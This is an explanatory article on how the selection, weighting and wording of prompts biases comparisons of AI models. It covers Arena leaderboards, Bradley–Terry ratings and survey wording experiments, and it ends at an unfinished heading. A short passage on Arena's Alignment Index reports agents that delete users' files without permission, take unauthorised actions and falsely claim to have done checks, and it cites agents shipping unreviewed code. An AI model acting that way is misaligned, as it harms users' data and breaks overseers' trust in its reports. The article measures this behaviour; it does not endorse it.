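# How the choice of prompts biases comparisons of AI models

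## How the questions enter a comparison of two models

To find out which of two AI language models is better, people usually give both the same prompts (questions or instructions) and compare the answers. Companies do this before they buy or release a model, researchers do it to measure progress, and operators of public leaderboards do it continuously. Two careful tests of the same models can produce different winners because the people who designed them chose different prompts.

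*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for comparing models. The evaluator, the person, organisation or model that writes or selects the prompts, collects each model's answer to every prompt. A judge, which may be an answer key, a human reader or another AI model, scores each answer. The evaluator then averages each model's scores and compares the averages. In many tests, the judge sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. The average is then a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beat the other's.

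A plain average gives every prompt equal weight, which makes sense only if the prompts are a fair sample of the uses the evaluator cares about. These uses, and the share of each, make up the target mix. A hospital and a software firm have different target mixes, and Ailem and colleagues note that the target for language models is usually not well defined.

### From votes to a rating

With dozens of models, a table of win rates for every pair becomes hard to read, so most leaderboards reduce it to one number per model. The older method is the Elo system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, according to *Ranking Unraveled* (2024). The difference between two players' ratings gives a predicted chance of winning, and after each game both ratings move in proportion to how far the result departed from the prediction. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous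 models' answers to their own prompts, began with Elo in 2023 and moved to the Bradley–Terry model later that year. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players who improve or decline. Most AI models stay fixed, so Bradley–Terry takes all the votes at once, ignores their order, and finds the strengths that make those votes most probable. If model *i* has strength θᵢ and model *j* has strength θⱼ, the chance that *i* beats *j* is

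$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Arena's *FAQ* still names this as the site's method in 2026.

Nothing in the equation refers to the prompt. A vote on a sonnet and a vote on a database query enter the fit in the same way, so the resulting strength is an average over whatever people happened to ask. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that queries in SQL, the standard database language, make up 0.6% of the prompts on Arena, so being the best model for SQL barely improves a model's ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) exploited this dependence on prompts and raised models by as many as 15 places by adding prompts of a chosen kind. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) took a benchmark of 500 prompts and added copies of those on which the top-ranked model did badly. After 250 additions,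 that model had fallen far down the Elo ranking, although none of its answers had changed.

### The gap formula

Divide the prompts into slices, groups of one kind such as coding or writing. Let *w*ₖ be the share of the test that falls in slice *k*, and let *g*ₖ be the gap in that slice, model A's average score minus model B's. The measured gap is then

$$G = \sum_k w_k \, g_k$$

This is only the arithmetic of averages, but most of the subject follows from it.

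Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts, with no ties. If coding is 30% of the test, A wins 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46% of prompts to B's 54%, so B leads by 8 points. If coding is 60% of the test, A wins 52% to B's 48% and leads by 4 points. The models and the judge are the same in both tests, so the 12-point difference is a selection effect, a change in the result caused by the choice of questions.

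A's overall lead over B is a weighted average of its leads in each slice, so it cannot lie outside the range of those leads. If A leads in every slice, it leads overall whatever share of the test each slice makes up. The evaluator can widen or narrow that lead by choosing among slices, but can reverse it only if A trails in at least one. With two slices, if A leads by *a* points in one and trails by *b* in the other, the models tie when the first slice makes up *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the test. In the example, that is one half. If A trailed by only 5 points on writing, B would come out ahead only if coding made up less than a fifth of the test.

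The guarantee is limited because slices are seldom uniform. A model can lead on coding as a whole and trail on building web pages, so an evaluator who replaces general coding prompts with web-page prompts changes the gap within the coding slice even though the slice's share stays the same. The formula is exact for average scores and win rates but not for Bradley–Terry strengths. Frick and colleagues point out that win rates averaged over a mix of prompts no longer follow the simple logistic curve, so an evaluator has to fit new strengths to the mix. This may matter little in practice. *DashArena* (2026), which tests eight models on building data dashboards, ranks them in the same order under Bradley–Terry, a related model with a Gaussian curve, and plain average win rates.

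### Lower scores and changed orders

A harder test lowers everybody's scores, which by itself has no bearing on who is better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses a decomposition from educational testing that makes the distinction exact. Leaving the judge aside for now, the score of model *s* on prompt *i* is

$$X_{si} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_i + \nu_{si}$$

where μ is the overall mean, νₛ the model's general strength, νᵢ the easiness of the prompt, and νₛᵢ whatever is particular to that model on that prompt. Subtract B's score from A's on the same prompt, and the mean and the easiness cancel:

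$$X_{Ai} - X_{Bi} = (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\nu_{Ai} - \nu_{Bi})$$

The first bracket is the same for every prompt, but the second varies from prompt to prompt, and this variation is the model-by-prompt interaction. Without it, the gap between the two models would be the same on every prompt, and the choice of prompts would not bias the comparison.

Which of two models wins depends a good deal on the prompt. Frick and colleagues trained a model to predict Arena votes from the prompt. The ordinary leaderboard predicts votes better than a coin flip, and knowing the prompt improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. By their estimates, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini beats the company's GPT-4o at arithmetic but loses to it at writing a suspenseful horror story.

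*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) found reversals of this kind among ten models in a set of about 140,000 Arena votes. Alibaba's Qwen-Max came second on complex coding prompts and ninth on creative ones, while xAI's Grok-4 came last on the coding prompts and first on the creative ones. The paper's method adds up the separate effects of several prompt tags. On the "code" tag alone Grok-4 was fifth, so its last place depends on the assumption that the effects add. Amazon's Nova Pro, by contrast, never ranked above seventh on any single tag, and no reasonable choice of topics would have put it first.

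Most topics change the ranking less than these examples might suggest. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted Arena prompts into 53 topics and compared the ranking in each with the overall one, using rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was below 0.75 for only two topics. It was lowest for data processing, at 0.60. Three of Anthropic's Claude models ranked in the top five on that topic, though none was in the overall top 20. In *DashArena*, removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places.

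The size of a change in scores is a poor guide to whether the models' ranking will change. Ailem and colleagues randomly reweighted the prompts of four older benchmarks, 100,000 times each. On three of them, a model's accuracy could shift by up to 10%. On one of those three, a test of logical inference called ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On the fourth benchmark, a news summarisation test, scores shifted by up to 3% and there were almost no reversals. Random weights on single prompts favour no topic, and statisticians use them to simulate drawing a new sample, so the ANLI result mostly means that the two models were level. Ailem and colleagues got a more informative result when they based the weights on clusters of prompts on which the models tended to succeed or fail together. Those weights moved some models by as many as five places.

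### Four choices

An evaluator can influence the gap by choosing the topics, wording the questions, searching for failures, or filtering the questions. Choosing topics sets the shares *w*ₖ directly, as in the coding and writing example.

Wording affects the gaps between the models, not the shares of each kind of question, because a phrasing can suit one model better than another. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar uses. Giving one model the instruction that suited it best, while leaving the others on their default instructions, changed the ranking. This set-up deliberately gave one model an advantage, so it indicates how far wording could move a ranking more than how far it usually does.

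Searching for failures means trying prompts until a model fails. This is the normal method of red-teaming, where testers try to draw out harmful answers and report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Filtering means keeping only some prompts from a large pool, such as those that best separate the models.

In both of these the evaluator looks at answers before settling on the prompts, and the formula explains why that is risky. Moving from shares *w*ₖ to new shares *w*′ₖ changes the measured gap by

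$$\Delta G = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\, g_k$$

Gains and losses tend to cancel when the shifts in share are unrelated to the gaps. But when researchers add prompts because one particular model failed on them, the shifts correlate with the gaps, and the terms add up instead of canceling. Liu and colleagues chose their 250 additional prompts this way.

Despite its risk, filtering can make a comparison more efficient. When Anand kept the prompts on which models' scores differed most, the variance due to the models rose from 0.0027 to about 0.70 in a pilot with 15 systems, so far fewer prompts were needed to tell the models apart. But in a simulation by Liu and colleagues, repeatedly adding the prompts that separated models best concentrated the test on a few skills at the expense of the rest. An evaluator who filters this way should check which skills the test still measures.

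### Noise, bias and the judge

Take the mix with 30% coding again and draw 100 prompts from it at random. A's expected win rate is 46%, but the luck of the draw has a standard error of about 5 points, and A will come out ahead in nearly one such test in five. With 2,500 prompts the standard error is 1 point and A will almost never come out ahead. This scatter is sampling noise, and more prompts of the same kind reduce it: four times as many prompts halve it. (Batches of near-identical prompts help less, by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect.)

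Now suppose the target mix was 60% coding, where A wins 52%. The tests with 100 and 2,500 prompts are both off by 6 points on average, but the larger one looks more trustworthy because its error bars are narrower. This error is bias, and removing it requires different prompts or different weights on the existing ones.

Published improvements are often too small to distinguish from noise, even before accounting for bias. Anand estimated that a benchmark of 500 prompts with one AI judge can reliably detect differences in win rate of about 10 points or more. The median of 53 improvements he collected from published papers was 7 points, and 70% were too small to detect reliably with benchmarks of the size the papers used. He measured the threshold with his own judges and baseline model, so the 70% figure is approximate.

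Reversals between slices call for the same caution, because each slice contains fewer prompts than the whole. For Qwen-Max, Avelar Menendez and colleagues give a 95% interval of first to third place on complex coding and fourth to tenth on creative prompts. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fourth on prompts with the "code" tag and seventh on those with the "complexity" tag, but its intervals, first to eighth and third to tenth, overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to collect enough votes for a narrow slice. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and that Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get them.

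A judge can tilt a comparison too, whatever the prompts. In Anand's experiment with AI judges, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. (Frick and colleagues found little of this among Arena's human voters.) Part of Anand's formula for the error in a comparison keeps the two sources apart:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \dots$$

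The first term is the model-by-prompt variance divided by the number of prompts. The second is the variance from different judges favouring different models, divided by the number of judges. Adding prompts shrinks the first term but not the second. It brings the estimate closer only to the result for the mix that the prompts came from, so the formula does not include selection bias.

Judge bias and prompt bias need different remedies. To reduce judge bias, an evaluator can use several judges, show each pair of answers in both orders, or correct for the judges' known preferences. *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards of Arena (called LMArena until January 2026), includes a correction for the style of answers, but this doesn't change the mix of prompts. To find out which kind of bias is present, an evaluator can keep the answers and change the judge, or keep the judge and change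 the prompts.

The choice of prompts also affects how much a comparison depends on the judge's taste. Jung and colleagues found that when one answer to a maths prompt was right and the other wrong, Arena voters chose the right one 74% of the time. More than 1,000 prompts in the same data were greetings such as "hi there". Voters named a winner in 79% of those comparisons, even though many of the replies hardly differed.

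## Deciding which questions the comparison should represent

The first step in a comparison is to state the target mix, naming the people whose questions count, the period, and the share of each kind of question. For example, the target might be "the requests our support staff sent to their current model between January and June, in the proportions in which they sent them." A target like "general ability" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a test with 30% coding prompts has too many or too few.

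The statement also has to specify whether it counts prompts, users or hours of work, because these can give very different mixes from the same log. If a programmer sends forty short prompts and a lawyer sends one long one, programming makes up 98% of the prompts, but programmers are only half of the users.

An evaluator who doesn't decide which questions to represent still ends up with a mix, usually of prompts that were easy to collect. On Arena, for example, visitors write the prompts, so the overall ranking represents the questions of people who choose to visit a website for comparing AI models.

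### What visitors to Arena ask

Jung and colleagues measured this mix in a public release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, which visitors cast between April and July 2025. To group the prompts by purpose, they had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each one. A clustering algorithm divided the descriptions into 400 groups, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, gathered those into 53 topics and 8 broad categories. The researchers then corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the groups.

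Sorting prompts into topics is partly arbitrary, so they repeated the procedure twice at each of six settings for the number of topics. They checked whether the same prompts consistently fell into the topics whose rankings differed most, or least, from the overall ranking. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts.

About 30% of the prompts on Arena concerned programming and software development, a share that nobody at Arena chose. Jung and colleagues attribute it to the many developers and AI practitioners among the visitors, whose needs may differ from those of other users.

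Some of the prompts were hardly requests for help. The greetings mentioned earlier seem to come from people checking that the site worked. Another 205 prompts asked, with small changes of wording, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question users like to try on new models.

Jung and colleagues warn that prompts like these add noise and can distort rankings, but their small share limits their effect. Greetings make up about 0.7% of the votes, so a model that won all of them instead of half would raise its overall win rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The share of programming prompts matters far more. A model that wins 60% of programming prompts and half of everything else gains 3 points overall.

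### How much the ranking depends on the topic

The rank correlation between the model ranking on a single topic and the overall leaderboard ranged from 0.60 for data processing to above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. The next-lowest correlations were 0.70 for building web pages and 0.76 for quick factual questions. Because technical topics fall at both ends of this range, "coding" is too coarse a category for a target mix. A firm that runs servers could trust the overall ranking much more than a firm that processes data.

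Data processing was also the topic on which three Claude models rose into the top five. Jung and colleagues asked an AI model to explain those votes, and its explanation was that Claude was correct and precise with structured data. This is weak evidence, since a model asked to justify a winner will generally produce reasons to praise it. The researchers argue that prompts demanding this kind of precision are, like SQL queries, too rare on Arena to raise a model's overall score much.

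The largest single departure was in mathematics, where MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked first despite ranking 19th overall. It won 138 maths votes and lost 30. It did best on algebra, with a 95% win rate, and on advanced number theory, with 92%. Its answers also ranked fourth on correctness.

To measure such departures, the researchers compared each model's win rate on a topic with its win rate on all the others and expressed the difference in standard errors. With 53 models and 53 topics, luck alone would push more than a hundred of the 2,809 combinations past 2 standard errors. MiniMax-M1's difference in maths exceeded 8, so its strength there is real. It is less certain that it was the best model at maths, because its record of 138 to 30 is a win rate of 82%, give or take about 6 points, and a close rival could fall within that range.

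Most topics have less data. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 97 votes per topic, or 70 after leaving out ties as Jung and colleagues did. A win rate near 50% based on 70 votes has a standard error of 6 percentage points. That much noise changes the order of closely matched models and lowers a topic's correlation with the overall ranking, even when the models' true order is the same. The researchers smoothed the win rates to allow for small samples, which makes extreme values less extreme but cannot replace the missing votes. So some of the gap between 0.60 and 1 is probably noise.

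The win rates also aren't adjusted for the strength of the opponents. Seventy votes spread over 52 possible opponents is fewer than two votes per opponent, so a model can rank higher in a topic because it happened to face weak opponents there. A Bradley–Terry fit within each topic would correct for this, though it would still be based on few votes. The study gives good evidence that some models have specialities that don't show in the overall ranking, but its exact topic ranks are less reliable, especially for small topics.

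### Changes in the mix over time

When nobody has stated what mix of prompts a comparison should represent, the mix can change without anyone deciding that it should. Since March 2026, Arena has turned one in ten of its ordinary chats with a single model into a vote between two models, and in May it began counting these votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the new votes come with more context from earlier in the conversation and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following.

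Arena wanted more votes, which narrow the error bars, and it expected scores to shift only slightly. It also added two statistical corrections: one removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to. These corrections address how people vote, but they don't restore the earlier mix of prompts. Without a stated target, nobody can say whether the new mix is better or worse than the old one.

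The change complicates comparisons across time, because the Bradley–Terry equation treats votes cast under the old and new mixes alike. A model that Arena retired in February 2026 received all its votes under the old mix, while a model released in June has received its votes under the new one.

Users' habits also change over time. In May 2026 Arena sorted more than 250,000 prompts from Code Arena, its section for web development, into seven categories. Over the five months of data, the share of requests for business websites, data tools and consumer apps grew, while the share for games and simulations shrank. Such a trend would lower the overall ranking of a model that is good at games, even if the quality of its work stayed the same.

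### Practising on the questions

A developer that knows the mix of prompts can train for it. Visitors repeat their own and each other's questions, as the 205 strawberry prompts show, so old prompts help predict future ones. The developers that hold the most old prompts therefore have the most material to train on.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated which developers hold the prompts that visitors type into Arena. Arena sends each prompt to two competing models, so a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers often has to rely on published data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues could not see what each developer had collected, so they used each developer's share of the votes as an estimate.

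By this measure, OpenAI had received 20.4% of the prompts and Google 19.2%, while the 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% combined. Singh and colleagues trace the differences to how often Arena shows each model, how many unreleased versions a developer enters, and which models Arena retires without notice. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of the votes in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. When the researchers entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

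Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but with different proportions from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when none of its training data came from Arena and 49.9% when 70% did. The benefit on other kinds of task was limited.

In the gap formula, this kind of training changes the gaps but not the shares. It raises one model's score in the slices that the leaderboard weights most heavily. The limited gain elsewhere matters most to a buyer, because a model can rise on Arena without improving much on questions that Arena's visitors seldom ask.

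The experiment does not measure how large this advantage is on the live leaderboard. Outsiders do not know how much Arena data the large companies train on, and the experiment's mixture contained 70%, which is a high proportion. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because large companies have far more Arena data than the researchers had. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

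### Arena's replies

LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. One passage is relevant to the supply of prompts, although it responds to a different criticism, that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best. A version chosen for its high score probably got that score partly by luck, but LMArena argues that this bias "vanishes rapidly due to continuous testing with fresh user feedback".

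New prompts come from the same kind of visitor as the old ones, so the mix stays the same, and a developer that has trained for that mix keeps its advantage. New votes do cancel out early luck, and new prompts make it useless to memorise answers to old ones, which is an improvement on a fixed benchmark.

Arena has responded to the problem of the prompt mix by publishing more rankings. It wrote that the growing variety of web development tasks "makes a single global leaderboard less sufficient", since a landing page and a physics simulation call for different abilities. In August 2026 it also added rankings for Agent Mode, in which a model works through a task with tools such as a web browser and a command line. Arena found that 69.1% of these tasks were office work, 39.0% general chat and 38.8% coding.

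Different models led different categories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at its "high" setting, came first overall and in office work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led in coding, and Claude Opus 5 at its "max" setting led in chat. The older Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall but third in chat, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each ranked more than twenty places lower in chat than in coding. Arena picked these examples from thirteen models to illustrate the point, so they probably overstate how much a typical model's rank changes between categories.

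Category rankings help a reader whose work falls into one category, but they are harder to combine. A task can belong to several categories, which is why the three shares add up to 147%. A buyer who wanted a comparison based on 60% office work and 40% coding could not simply weight the two rankings, since tasks in both categories would count twice. To make that comparison possible, Arena would have to publish either the individual votes or results for categories that do not overlap.

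Most readers will also look first at the overall ranking, which still reflects the mix of prompts that visitors submit. Arena defends this mix as coming from real use. When it dropped "LM" from its name, Arena wrote that its users' conversations give "signals of real-world utility that no static benchmark can capture on its own".

That argument is stronger for some parts of the site than for others. A greeting or a strawberry question tests the model much as a benchmark question does, but is less carefully written. Agent Mode provides better evidence of real work. In one week in 2026, Arena counted 160,480 tasks and more than 50,000 downloads of the resulting files, which suggests that many people wanted the results. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research at 10.8% and planning at 10.6%. However, these tasks come from Arena's users, and a hospital or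 a tax office would have different ones.

### When users choose an agent's tasks

Agent Mode has one feature that makes the comparison between models fairer. The site assigns a model to each session at random, so in the long run every model receives the same range of opening requests. For each model *m*, Arena's original method estimates

$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y(m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{baseline})]$$

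where *Y* is the outcome of a session, such as whether the user marked the task a success, and the baseline is a model drawn at random from those on offer. Both averages run over the sessions that visitors started, with more weight on recent ones. Random assignment means that no model benefits from getting easier opening requests. The result still holds only for the mix of tasks that recent visitors brought.

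After the opening request, a model's answers influence what the user asks next. Arena reports that people stay longer with some models than with others. A user who is pleased with a first draft may ask for something harder, while a disappointed user may leave, so the better model can get harder tasks than its rival. Long sessions also made popular models look expensive when Arena measured cost, so it counted at most the first three tasks of each session. An evaluator worried about differences in task difficulty could apply the same limit to quality scores, or score only the first task.

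The choice of tasks matters differently when a comparison measures conduct. In October 2026 Arena launched its Alignment Index, which measures how often agents misbehave. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists three kinds of failure: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, such as claiming to have made a check that never happened. For the launch, Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, though even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission.

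An agent can delete a user's files only in sessions that involve them, so its overall rate of deletions depends on how common those sessions are. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 2% of the sessions that involve a user's files. If half of all sessions involve files, its overall rate is 1%. If a tenth do, its rate is 0.2%, and the model looks five times safer although its behaviour hasn't changed. When every model gets the same tasks, the mix of tasks affects all their rates, but it changes their ranking only if they fail at different kinds of task. For example, one model might be careless with files and another might overstate how much research it has done. The first would then look worse than the second on a site with many coding sessions, and better on a site with many research sessions.

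The same dependence appears in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used an AI judge to look for misbehaviour in records of agents at work. One of its criteria for a severe case is that the agent sent unreviewed code straight into a live product, which only an agent with access to a live product can do.

Agents on Arena have more opportunities for misconduct as the site adds features. Since August 2026 users have been able to connect their GitHub repositories, and in late October Arena (2026) added connections to Gmail, calendars and other everyday tools. An agent that can read and send someone's email can overstep in more ways than one that can only write documents. If the rate of unauthorised actions rises in the following months, Arena will need to separate the sessions with such access from the rest before it can attribute the increase to the models.

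Tasks from real users show how often an agent misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it, which a test designed to provoke failures cannot show. For a company, the useful figure would be the failure rate in sessions where the agent has the same kinds of access the company intends to grant.

### Repeated questions in fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark avoids the shifts that affect Arena because every model answers the same prompts. Its mix of questions still depends on how its creators collected them, and the number of questions on a subject may be a poor guide to the subject's importance.

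Suppose 20 questions in a benchmark of 100 depend on the same trick, so a model tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. Model A answers 15 of these correctly and 48 of the other 80, for a total of 63. Model B answers 5 of them correctly and 56 of the others, for a total of 61. A scores higher, but if the 20 related questions counted as one, A would score 60% and B 69%. Whoever built the benchmark may never have intended one trick to make up a fifth of the test.

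Ailem and colleagues, whose reweighting experiments came up earlier, looked for such groups in existing benchmarks by comparing which prompts each model got right. Success on one prompt was correlated with success on others more than chance would explain. They traced this partly to prompts with similar meanings and partly to shared points of failure, where the same models fail questions that look unrelated. An editor can find prompts with similar meanings by reading the benchmark, but finding shared points of failure requires the models' results.

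Taking these groups into account moved some models by as many as five places. Correlated prompts make the error bars too narrow, since 20 versions of one question provide less information than 20 different questions. They also give extra weight to the skill they all test, and collecting more prompts in the same way would not fix this.

Whether an evaluator should give each group of similar questions equal weight depends on why the questions repeat. If they repeat because someone wrote many variants of a template, the repetition doesn't reflect how often users ask them, and the evaluator should reduce its weight. If a support desk receives the same question about passwords every day, the repetition is part of the job, and a comparison for that desk should keep it. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the correlation alone, and needs to state what mix of questions the comparison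 should represent.

### Actual use, one buyer's use or equal weights

The target mix could reasonably match what people in general ask, match what a particular user asks, or weight all topics equally. The choice can change which model leads. In the previous section's example, A wins 60% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If people in general use the models for coding 30% of the time, B leads by 8 points. If a software firm uses them for coding 80% of the time, A leads by 12. If the two topics count equally, the models tie.

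**Actual use** means weighting each kind of prompt by how often people ask it. This suits a public leaderboard because it has a clear purpose, which is to show which model gives those people the better answer more often. But it is hard to decide which people to represent. Arena alone has at least two mixes of prompts, one from its chat section and another from Agent Mode, and neither comes from a random sample of the more than a billion people who use AI.

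Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. A wrong answer about a drug dose costs more than a dull birthday poem. An evaluator can allow for this by multiplying each share by the value of a good answer and rescaling so that the weights add up to one:

$$w_k = \frac{f_k v_k}{\sum_j f_j v_j}$$

Here *f*ₖ is how often people ask questions of kind *k*, and *v*ₖ is how much a good answer to one is worth. If legal questions make up 5% of a firm's prompts but each matters twenty times as much as any other prompt, they should get 51% of the weight. The values are a matter of judgement, and people will disagree about them, but leaving them out means assuming that all prompts matter equally, which is usually a worse judgement.

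Rare topics can matter a lot to some users. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, less than 1% of the total. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, ranked 16 places lower on these than overall. The sample was small, and the drop would hardly affect a leaderboard based on actual use, but a newsroom or school choosing a model would want to know about it.

**One buyer's use** is the easiest mix of questions to define well. The buyer takes a sample of its own past requests, sorts them by kind and works out each kind's share. It can then run those requests on the candidate models or use the shares to weight someone else's results. Jung and colleagues built a tool for the second approach. Users choose topics from the Arena data, set a weight for each and see how the ranking changes. A later section covers prompt-specific leaderboards, which extend this approach.

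Survey researchers do much the same when too few young people answer a poll and they give more weight to those who did. Reweighting makes the result less precise. If 30% of 2,500 votes are on coding and they are reweighted for the firm that needs 80%, most of the result rests on 750 coding votes, and the whole set is only as informative as about 1,140 votes collected in the right proportions. Reweighting also assumes that Arena's coding prompts resemble the firm's. If visitors mostly ask for small web pages and the firm maintains old banking software, reweighting will not help much, and the firm should test the models on its own prompts.

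A buyer's past requests also underrepresent the tasks that the current model does badly, because people stop asking for them. If a model is poor at spreadsheets, its log will contain few spreadsheet tasks, and a comparison based on that log will undervalue a model that is good at them. The buyer can reduce this problem by asking staff what they would like to delegate and adding some of those tasks.

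**Equal weight per topic** needs no usage data, keeps one popular topic from dominating, and stays the same when users change their habits. Companies that combine several benchmarks into one score often choose it. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis explains in *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* that its Coding Agent Index is a plain average of three benchmarks. However, the firm notes that agents' performance can differ widely between answering questions about code, changing it and working in a terminal.

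The result of equal weighting depends on how the topics are divided. If the evaluator in the example splits coding into web pages and everything else, and leaves writing whole, coding makes up two thirds of the test and the tie becomes a 7-point lead for A. The same thing could happen with real data. Three of the eight broad categories that Jung and colleagues used concern software, AI or computing infrastructure. Equal weights would give these three 37.5% of the total, more than the roughly 30% that developer and AI topics already have on Arena, so using them to correct for the surplus of programmers would make the imbalance worse.

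A buyer should compare models on its own mix of questions, giving more weight to those where a good answer is worth more, even if it can only roughly estimate how often each kind comes up. A public leaderboard serves many buyers, and its headline ranking is better based on actual use than on equal weights for every topic, provided that its operators say whose use it reflects and publish separate results for each topic. Equal weights suit a narrower purpose, such as testing a claim that a model is good across a given list of subjects, and the choice of subjects then needs as much justification as the result.

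Evaluators should choose the mix before they see the results. In the example, someone who already knew that A was better at coding could choose a mix that made A win, made B win or produced a tie, and could give a respectable reason for any of these choices. If evaluators also publish the result for every slice, readers who prefer a different mix can calculate the ranking it would give.

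## Wording the questions

After choosing what to ask about, the evaluator must decide how to word each question. A maths problem can end with "give only the answer" or "think step by step", and a question about politics can require a yes or no answer or allow "it depends". A wording effect is the change in a result caused by phrasing the same question differently. Survey researchers have measured wording effects in people since the 1940s, and their experiments show when these effects bias a comparison and when they cancel out.

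### Split ballots in surveys

The standard method is the split ballot. A researcher randomly divides a sample into two halves and gives each half a different wording of the question. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling noise comes from the wording.

Donald Rugg published the classic example in 1941. He asked half of an American sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers seem equivalent. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give the figures as 62% and 46%, probably because they include people with no opinion in the total. On that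 count, a majority opposed the speeches only when the question used "allow".

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples, mostly of students and online volunteers, and found the same asymmetry, on average a larger one than Rugg's. The asymmetry is less dependable when the topic changes. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic cites, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. In the same year, there was almost no gap for a speech by an "admitted communist", which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis in which the effect was large on average but varied so much that some experiments would be expected to show the reverse. An evaluator therefore can't measure a wording effect on one question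 and subtract it from the results of another.

Researchers have offered two explanations for the asymmetry. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* attributes it to indifferent people, who support neither forbidding nor allowing the speech. They count as tolerant when asked about forbidding it and as opponents when asked about allowing it. The paper backs this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* argues that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into a yes or a no, which would make the two questions equally valid. On either account, no single wording gives the "real" percentage.

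An earlier question can affect answers as much as the wording does. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so when they had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. When Klein and colleagues repeated this with North Korea or another suitable country, the effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, but clear when they pooled all the samples. Many samples had only about 100 people, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Evaluators of AI models can avoid the influence of earlier questions by starting a new conversation for each prompt.

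### When a wording effect cancels out

These experiments show that wording changes how many people support something. Wording biases a comparison between two groups only if it changes the gap between them.

Sometimes a question's wording changes the answers without biasing the comparison. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, examined two experiments in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One added a "don't know" option and the other rewrote an agree–disagree question. Both changes affected the answers in 1974, and generally did so again in 1982, with no sign that the effects had grown or shrunk. A researcher who used the same version in both years would have found about the same trend, whichever version they chose.

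In other cases, wording changes the gap between groups. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski analysed split ballots from the same survey. In 1985, 17.5% of men and 21.7% of women said the country spent too little on "welfare". Among those asked about "assistance to the poor" instead, 66.6% of men and 64.0% of women said it spent too little. The change in wording turned a 4-point lead for women into a small lead for men. However, Rasinski treats the second pair of figures as roughly equal, and the difference in how wording affected men and women is only just statistically significant.

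A better-supported case is an experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described in 1981. They asked some people whether an opponent of religion should "be allowed to speak" and others whether such a person should "be allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the test on 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. The researchers argue that freedom is a less prominent value in those six countries. Adding "the freedom" would therefore make Canadians look more tolerant relative to Swedes, even though both groups heard the same question.

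Comparing two AI models on an identical prompt is still unfair if the wording suits one better than the other.

### Testing wordings on models

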